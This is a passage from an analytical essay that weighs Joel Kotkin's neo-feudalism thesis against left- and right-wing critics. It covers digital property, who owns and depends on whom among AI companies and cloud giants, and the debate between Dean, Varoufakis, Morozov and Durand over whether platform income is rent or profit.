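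Kotkin also uses the comparison to make predictions, and these depend on the history being right. In his chapter "Peasant Rebellions", he links present discontent to the conditions that led to medieval uprisings. He expected economic insecurity and anger over immigration to drive the new revolts. Wakeling, writing during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, noted that neither had caused those protests, although he thought economic frustration had made them worse.

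### Platforms, property and competition

Littlejohn also complains that Kotkin missed the closest parallels with feudalism, several of which involve technology. One is private governance, in which companies make and enforce rules for the public. Wakeling describes an example in Quillette, without calling it feudal. In 2020, Twitter began attaching fact-checking labels to tweets, including some by the president of the United States. Wakeling sympathised with the company, which would also have faced criticism for doing nothing. But a private firm was judging a head of state's public statements under rules it had written, which comes close to the political sense of feudalism. Twitter's power had limits, since the president could speak elsewhere and Congress could change the law.

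The other parallel is what Littlejohn calls "pre-Lockean concepts of property". He doesn't elaborate, but John Locke argued that people own what they produce by their labour, whereas a medieval tenant held land on a lord's conditions. Buyers of digital goods are often closer to the tenant, because they receive a licence that the seller can withdraw. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-readers, and refunded them, after discovering that the supplier had no right to sell the book. A bookshop that had sold printed copies could not have taken them back.

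Littlejohn is a little unfair to say that Kotkin explores almost none of this. According to Kopp, Kotkin argues that people who give technology firms their personal data in exchange for free services are becoming "digital serfs" with no assets of their own. But most people never thought of that data as property. Books and films that people have paid for but can still lose would have illustrated Kotkin's theme of declining ownership better.

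Kotkin's claim that technology is eroding millennials' social skills has less to do with feudalism. Wakeling, a millennial himself, responds by quoting the etiquette writer Emily Post, who complained in the 1920s that people could no longer get through an evening on conversation alone. The quotation doesn't settle much, because a complaint that was wrong in the 1920s could be right today. Wakeling also doubts that the claim is relevant, and this objection is more persuasive because young people's poor social skills would be a problem under any economic system.

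Arnold Kling finds Kotkin more convincing on technology than on wages. In Econlib, he contrasts the late 1990s, when new firms rushed into search, online shopping and software, with the later boom, which seemed to entrench the leading firms. Physical capital, which he had expected to matter less, matters again because training large AI models requires enormous amounts of computing equipment.

### AI and the middle class

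In his Times column *Tech bros threaten to make serfs of us all*, Marriott (2025) extends Kotkin's argument to AI's effect on the middle class. He begins with the historian Norman Cantor, who imagined a medieval Frenchman visiting ancient Egypt and seeing nothing wrong with its social order. Cantor considered rule by a small aristocratic elite normal from about 3000 BC until at least 1700.

Marriott argues that a literate middle class of merchants, lawyers and journalists helped to end this in Europe, partly through eighteenth-century books and pamphlets. If AI takes over most intellectual work, that class could lose its economic position. People absorbed in their screens might also lose the ability to read and reason, which earlier reformers had used against the aristocracy. Marriott calls this an unlikely worst case, and it depends on whether the reports he mentions of disappearing graduate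 jobs are true.

Marriott's argument doesn't fit easily into Kotkin's scheme. The journalists and lawyers Marriott describes opposed the aristocracy, but Kotkin places many journalists and lawyers in the clerisy, so the oligarchs would lose some of their defenders if these people were replaced. Kotkin could reply that companies that control what people read would have less need of a clerisy. Cantor's example also raises a problem for the term "neo-feudalism", because he treats ancient Egypt as an oligarchy thousands of years before feudalism. If oligarchy is the usual condition of complex societies, there is no need to name its return after a medieval system.

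Pictures of technology executives at Trump's inauguration reminded Marriott of Cantor. The executives looked to him like barons lined up behind their king. Kotkin later used a dinner with many similar guests to argue that the barons were in charge. Rich men appearing with a president could mean either that he has power over them or that they have power over him.

### Who owns the AI companies

Kotkin claims in spiked that many big AI companies are "largely owned" by the existing technology giants. In support, he quotes a remark he calls recent, from *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* by Kak, Myers West and Whittaker (2023). Despite the title, they argued mainly that AI start-ups depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power and access to customers. A start-up can depend on these companies in this way without selling them shares.

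Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, about six weeks after Kotkin's essay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Amazon also has notes that it can convert into shares under certain conditions. If it converted all of them, its stake would rise to 23.6 percent, and Amazon and Google would together own a little over a third of the company.

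OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a larger corporate shareholder in Microsoft. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation appoints the whole board and can replace directors at any time.

New investment has since changed those shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, $35 billion of it conditionally, and that Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank put in $30 billion each. The technology writer M.G. Siegler roughly estimated that, if all the money arrived, Microsoft would own 23 percent, SoftBank 13 percent, Amazon 6 percent and Nvidia 4 percent. Together they would own 46 percent, or 33 percent without SoftBank, which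 mainly invests in other companies' technology.

"Largely owned" therefore exaggerates the giants' stakes in both companies, and those stakes have not given them control of either. Kotkin's description fits models that the giants develop themselves, such as Google's Gemini. He also allowed that some AI companies might join the elite. Anthropic is a good candidate because its seven founders control such a large company that they look more like new oligarchs than servants of the old ones.

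The evidence for dependence is much stronger. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much computing it uses. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies may put their own computing needs, or those of its competitors, ahead of its own.

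But the technology giants have also come to depend on the AI companies. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Microsoft has to be careful with a customer that provides so much of its revenue.

Kotkin's figure for the economic value of AI is even older than his quotation. He writes that PricewaterhouseCoopers estimates AI will add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030. The firm published that number in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, as the most AI might add to output in 2030. It covers the whole economy, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't show how much of the money would go to the oligarchs.

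## Left-wing responses and the comparison with Dean and Varoufakis

Left-wing writers mostly agree with Kotkin that the owners of large technology companies have too much power, but they distrust his reasons for saying so. Jodi Dean, an American political theorist and communist, discussed him in the Los Angeles Review of Books in May 2020, the month his book came out. She argued that he wants working-class people to side with one group of capitalists against another. On her reading, he favours fossil fuels, real estate and large-scale farming, and opposes green technology entrepreneurs and their allies in finance.

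In an article that February, Dean had cited Kotkin's 2014 book, *The New Class Conflict*, so she was probably judging him by that book. Her account of who would gain is plausible, since oil companies and house builders would benefit from looser climate and planning rules. But workers who drive to their jobs might benefit too, and the real estate industry might not all support Kotkin, because he wants cheaper houses, which would help builders and young buyers but hurt landlords.

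The left-wing magazine CounterPunch called Kotkin a "fan" of Donald Trump, citing his 2017 Daily Beast article *Here's How Donald Trump Could End America's New Feudalism*. The title supports the charge, but the magazine also quotes a sentence in which Kotkin mentions "all the awfulness associated with Trump" and attributes his election to Americans who wouldn't accept their place in a technocratic order. The Claremont Review of Books makes the opposite complaint, that Kotkin is too put off by Trump's personality to understand him. Both could be partly right if Kotkin sympathised with Trump's voters and some of his economic nationalism but disliked the man. In 2026 Kotkin described Trump as "clearly cowed" by the oligarchs, which one wouldn't expect from an admirer.

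CounterPunch also considers the feudal label empty, because Amazon's packers earn wages and, unlike serfs, can be dismissed at any time. As a precedent for companies that pressure governments, it cites the German electrical firm AEG, which Lenin reported as controlling 175 to 200 companies before the First World War. The point about wages weakens Kotkin's thesis only a little, because his new serfs can earn wages and still have little prospect of owning anything.

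Evgeny Morozov, writing in New Left Review in 2022, called Kotkin the most vocal proponent of the thesis on the right. He complained that left and right now described the new order in the same way, and thought left-wing writers had borrowed the language of feudalism because they couldn't explain the digital economy with their own theories. This agreement is weak evidence against the description, since people with opposite politics can both be right. It is also limited, because Kotkin, Dean and Yanis Varoufakis differ about what caused the change and what to do about it.

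### Dean's servants and Varoufakis's cloud

Dean identifies four features of neofeudalism: parcellated sovereignty, new lords and peasants, abandoned hinterlands, and a widespread sense of catastrophe. She sees parcellated sovereignty when cities negotiate with Amazon as if it were another state, and when contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, she also points to Ferguson, Missouri, where the authorities told police to issue citations to raise revenue, much of it from poor Black residents. Ferguson is a good example of taking money by force, but it is weak evidence of private power because the city government took the money.

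Dean sees a relationship like that of lords and peasants on digital platforms, which she calls the new watermills. A medieval lord could own the local watermill and oblige his peasants to pay to grind their grain there. Platforms gain both by charging for a service and by collecting data about the people who use it.

The hinterlands are places that have lost their industry and now depend on warehouses, call centres and discount shops. Kotkin's reviewers objected that rich cities are hardly medieval, but Dean can cite the Marxist historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, who described medieval cities as oligarchies that drew wealth from the surrounding countryside. The sense of catastrophe varies by class, with some billionaires planning to escape to sea or into space and poorer people turning to opioids or alcohol.

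Dean blames neo-feudalism on neoliberalism, meaning the privatisation, deregulation and free trade of the past forty years. In *Capital's Grave* (2025), she emphasises service work. She reports that services provide 70 to 80 percent of employment in high-income countries, and says most workers in advanced economies have gone from producers to servants. But service employment includes surgeons, bus drivers and software engineers as well as nannies, and many of their customers aren't rich, so the figure is better evidence of a decline in factory work than of a return of servants.

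In *Techno-Feudalism Is Taking Over*, Varoufakis (2021), an economist and former Greek finance minister, recalled a morning in August 2020 when Britain announced that national income had fallen by over 20 percent, and the London stock market rose by more than 2 percent within minutes. He took this as a sign that central bank money had replaced private profit as the driver of the economy. One morning's trading is weak evidence for so large a claim, because share prices depend on what investors expect, and investors already knew that the pandemic had shut businesses.

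In *Quantity to Quality*, a later New Left Review interview, Varoufakis says that states created $35 trillion between 2009 and 2023 while cutting public spending. Austerity held down demand, so ordinary firms had little reason to invest, and much of the money went into property and technology companies. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Have We Entered a New Feudal Era?*, the owners of these companies spent the money on server farms, cables, warehouses and artificial intelligence laboratories.

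Varoufakis calls the result cloud capital. It is built to change what people do, for example by steering them towards a purchase, whereas a steam engine helps to make cloth. Its users help to build it without pay whenever they post a photograph or write a review, so he calls them cloud serfs. The owners can charge businesses for access to those users, and he calls this income cloud rent. In *Technofeudalism* (2023), he declares capitalism dead only "in the sense that its dynamics no longer govern our economies". He still thinks factories and other conventional businesses produce all the surplus, and that the cloud owners take a large part of it.

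| | Kotkin | Dean | Varoufakis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Online natural monopolies, dear housing, green policy and lost industry | Neoliberal policy, and capital moving from production into rent | A privatised internet, and central bank money after 2008 and 2020 |
| Lords | Technology oligarchs, whom the clerisy supports | Platform owners, financiers and landlords | Owners of cloud capital |
| Serfs | Workers with little chance of owning property | Service workers, platform workers and users | Unpaid users |
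| Role of the state | Grows stronger, but gives way to the oligarchs | Shares its authority with companies and collects money by force | Supplied the money, and is hard to separate from the technology firms |
| Has capitalism ended? | No, but it has lost competition and mobility | It is turning into something else | Yes as the dominant system, though a capitalist sector survives |
| Remedy | Wider property ownership and restraints on monopoly | Universal basic services, led by service workers, on the way to communism | Common ownership of cloud capital, and firms run by their employees |

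Dean has become more cautious about claiming that capitalism has ended. In 2020 she wrote that capitalism had "already become something worse", but in *Capital's Grave* she describes a period of transition in which two sets of economic laws operate at once.

The remedies don't divide neatly into left and right. Dean rejects a universal basic income because it would give city tenants barely enough to pay their landlords. Her objection resembles Kotkin's fear of a serflike life in rented apartments. She wants the state to provide services directly and expects teachers, nurses and hotel workers to lead the struggle for them. She also wants to abolish private property, while Kotkin wants people to own it.

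According to The Monthly (2023), Varoufakis keeps the plan for an alternative economy that he set out before *Technofeudalism*. Under it, each employee has one share and one vote in the company, and the central bank pays everyone a regular basic income. He hopes to achieve this through an alliance of wage workers, users and even some businesses that depend on platforms, which would start with one-day strikes and boycotts. The small shopkeepers in Kotkin's yeomanry could join this alliance, but they might refuse if it meant giving their employees control of their shops.

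### Who gets the thirty dollars

To illustrate the differences, suppose a small firm sells kitchen goods through an online marketplace that keeps $30 of every $100 in sales. The goods cost the firm $60 to make, so it has $10 left.

Kotkin would see a seller who pays a platform's fee as a member of the yeomanry paying a monopolist. In Marriott's summary of his view, the oligarchs monopolise the "digital territory" on which modern workers depend. If the seller could choose among several marketplaces of similar size, the fee might fall, and Kotkin would not object to whatever the platform then earned.

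Dean would call the $30 a rent for access to the market, like the charge at the lord's mill, and add that the platform also keeps the data from each sale. The seller owns the tools but has to work partly for someone else's benefit. Dean wouldn't expect a second platform to solve the problem, because she thinks capitalist competition itself produced these intermediaries.

Varoufakis regards the $30 as cloud rent, taken out of value that the seller's workers and suppliers created. In his theory, the seller is still a capitalist but has become a vassal, the word Doctorow (2023) uses to explain the idea in *Cory Doctorow reviews my TECHNOFEUDALISM for truthdig*. Varoufakis says Amazon takes up to 40 percent of a product's price, leaving the seller almost nothing to reinvest. If enough sellers are in this position, investment falls across the economy.

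Morozov would probably first ask what the platform does for the money. If it spends $22 of the $30 on storage, delivery, staff and computers, and needs another $3 to give investors an ordinary return, only the remaining $5 depends on its power over the seller. He would treat the platform as a capitalist firm that sells a service at a profit, even if it uses its size to charge too much.

The size of a fee therefore doesn't show how much of it is rent. Varoufakis's 40 percent figure has the same weakness, because Amazon's charges to many sellers include storage and delivery, which they would otherwise have to buy elsewhere. Still, if competition or regulation removed the $5, the seller's income would rise by half, from $10 to $15. Kotkin can complain about the $5 without deciding whether it is rent or monopoly profit.

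### Whether technology firms behave like capitalists

Morozov's main argument against the left-wing theories is that technology companies invest heavily, while idle landlords don't. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its spending on research and development from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Morozov asks why these companies would spend so much if they could live on rent.

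Morozov also thinks critics of tech companies focus too much on users' data. Spotify collects plenty of it but lost $810 million in 2020, partly because it has to pay music labels for the songs. Google's search engine is far more profitable, and Morozov points out that it pays most publishers nothing for the pages it indexes. In his view, Spotify and Google both produce something and sell it, or sell advertising beside it, while the music labels are closer to rentiers, people who live on rent. He allows that Google's data may earn it some rent.

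Dean's reply in New Left Review uses the example of Uber. The driver owns the car, often with a loan, and pays for fuel and repairs. She argues that the passenger, not Uber, buys the driver's labour, and Uber takes a fee for bringing them together. The driver once used the car for leisure but now has to use it to earn money for Uber and repay the loan, and the debt makes it hard to leave Uber.

Dean accepts that such companies invest heavily but says that much of the money goes into destroying competitors. Uber spent investors' money on cheap rides and driver bonuses until it was established in a city, then raised its fees. This reply to Morozov works better for Uber than for Amazon, whose warehouses do useful work whatever happens to its rivals. Dean also mentions the British ruling of February 2021 that Uber's drivers were not independent contractors. The ruling fits her theory poorly,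 because the judges treated Uber much like an ordinary employer and overruled the terms it had written for itself.

The French economist Cédric Durand, whose book *Technoféodalisme* (2020) came out before Varoufakis's, concedes more. In *Scouting capital's frontiers* (Durand, 2022), he agrees that technology firms invest and innovate, and that they can lose their position, as the social network MySpace did to Facebook. But he thinks they invest to control how other people find information and do business. He compares their income to a road toll, or to the levy a medieval lord took from his peasants.

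Durand borrows the historian Guy Bois's definition of feudalism as small individual production combined with a levy that lords imposed by political force. He admits that small individual production is missing today, when almost everyone depends on a vast network of other people's work. He keeps the levy, although platforms don't collect their fees by force. His economic evidence is also too general to show that technology firms in particular have stopped producing. He cites a half-century decline in investment in rich countries and a rise in the top 1 percent's share of income in North America from 10.8 percent in 1980 to 19.4 percent in 2020.

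The large sums these firms have since spent on AI data centres fit both accounts. As Morozov would expect, the firms are investing on a scale that no idle landlord would attempt. The spending also makes it very hard for a small rival to enter the market, a point Durand made about cloud computing in 2022. The two men were still arguing at the end of 2025, when Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, replied to a new attack by Morozov and to Frédéric Lordon, who feared that the theory would turn people against one form of capitalism rather than capitalism itself.

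In his review essay *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism* (American Affairs, 2025), Alex Hochuli mostly sides with Morozov. He thinks Varoufakis reduces feudalism to the claim that rent now exceeds profit, and misunderstands rent. A landlord can charge for land that nobody produced, but companies have to build their platforms, so Hochuli calls anything they charge above the competitive price monopoly profit. He adds that supermarkets have long had similar power over their suppliers, and that French farmers were protesting about it in the 1960s.

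Hochuli is harder on Dean, who he says lumps everything bad together. He notes that she presents feudalism as a way of looking at capitalism but elsewhere calls it "the operating system for the present". Dean distinguishes neo-feudalism from capitalism by arguing that workers, who once sold their labour, now pay a fee to enter the market where they can sell it. Hochuli replies that migrants pay recruitment agents thousands of dollars for jobs in the Gulf States, and that the old company towns paid workers in tokens that bought overpriced goods. Both are familiar parts of the history of capitalism, so charging workers for access isn't enough to show that capitalism is ending.

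### Which objections reach Kotkin

Most of the dispute over rent and profit doesn't affect Kotkin's claims. He calls the technology companies monopolies, which can exist under capitalism, so he doesn't have to show that their income differs in kind from profit. Hochuli's argument does count against the word "neo-feudalism", because it implies that Kotkin is describing a familiar capitalist problem.

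Morozov's investment figures are a bigger problem for Kotkin. He says that the oligarchs no longer had to compete for their markets once they had won them, but a company that felt so safe would have less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on research. Durand gives Kotkin a possible answer, that the spending keeps competitors out. If so, the oligarchs are less secure than Kotkin suggests, because they have to keep spending to defend their position.

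Morozov argues that talk of feudal lords hides how much the American government did to build Silicon Valley through military spending and surveillance. He mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who led a Pentagon advisory board. This objection applies to Kotkin as much as to Dean. Dean answers that a government may help an industry because the industry controls the government. That is possible, but she, like Kotkin, needs evidence of which side gives way when the two disagree.

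Watkins (2025) put this disagreement to Durand and Morozov in a public discussion, *How Big Tech Became Part of the State*. One reading was that the technology billionaires had challenged the state, and the other was that the Republican Party had tamed them and they were lining up behind Trump to offer tribute. Kotkin rejected the second reading a year later, when he wrote about the oligarchs' dinner with Trump and Xi.

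In *Capital's Grave*, Dean warns that a comparison with feudalism, including her own, can make capitalism look good. She gives Kotkin as her example, calling his argument a "populist defense of carbon capitalism". Kotkin doesn't share her worry and could accept much of that description, since he wants to protect suburban home ownership and a competitive market economy. Hochuli points out that many people on the left want something similar. Young socialists and Trump's supporters both tend to look back to the postwar decades, when a factory wage could support a family.

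Hochuli doubts that anyone can bring those decades back, because manufacturing now employs far fewer people and earns lower profits. This is a serious problem for Kotkin's hope of restoring a broad class of property owners, at least where he expects industry to provide the wages. It matters less for his housing proposals, since a city can allow more homes without reopening its factories.
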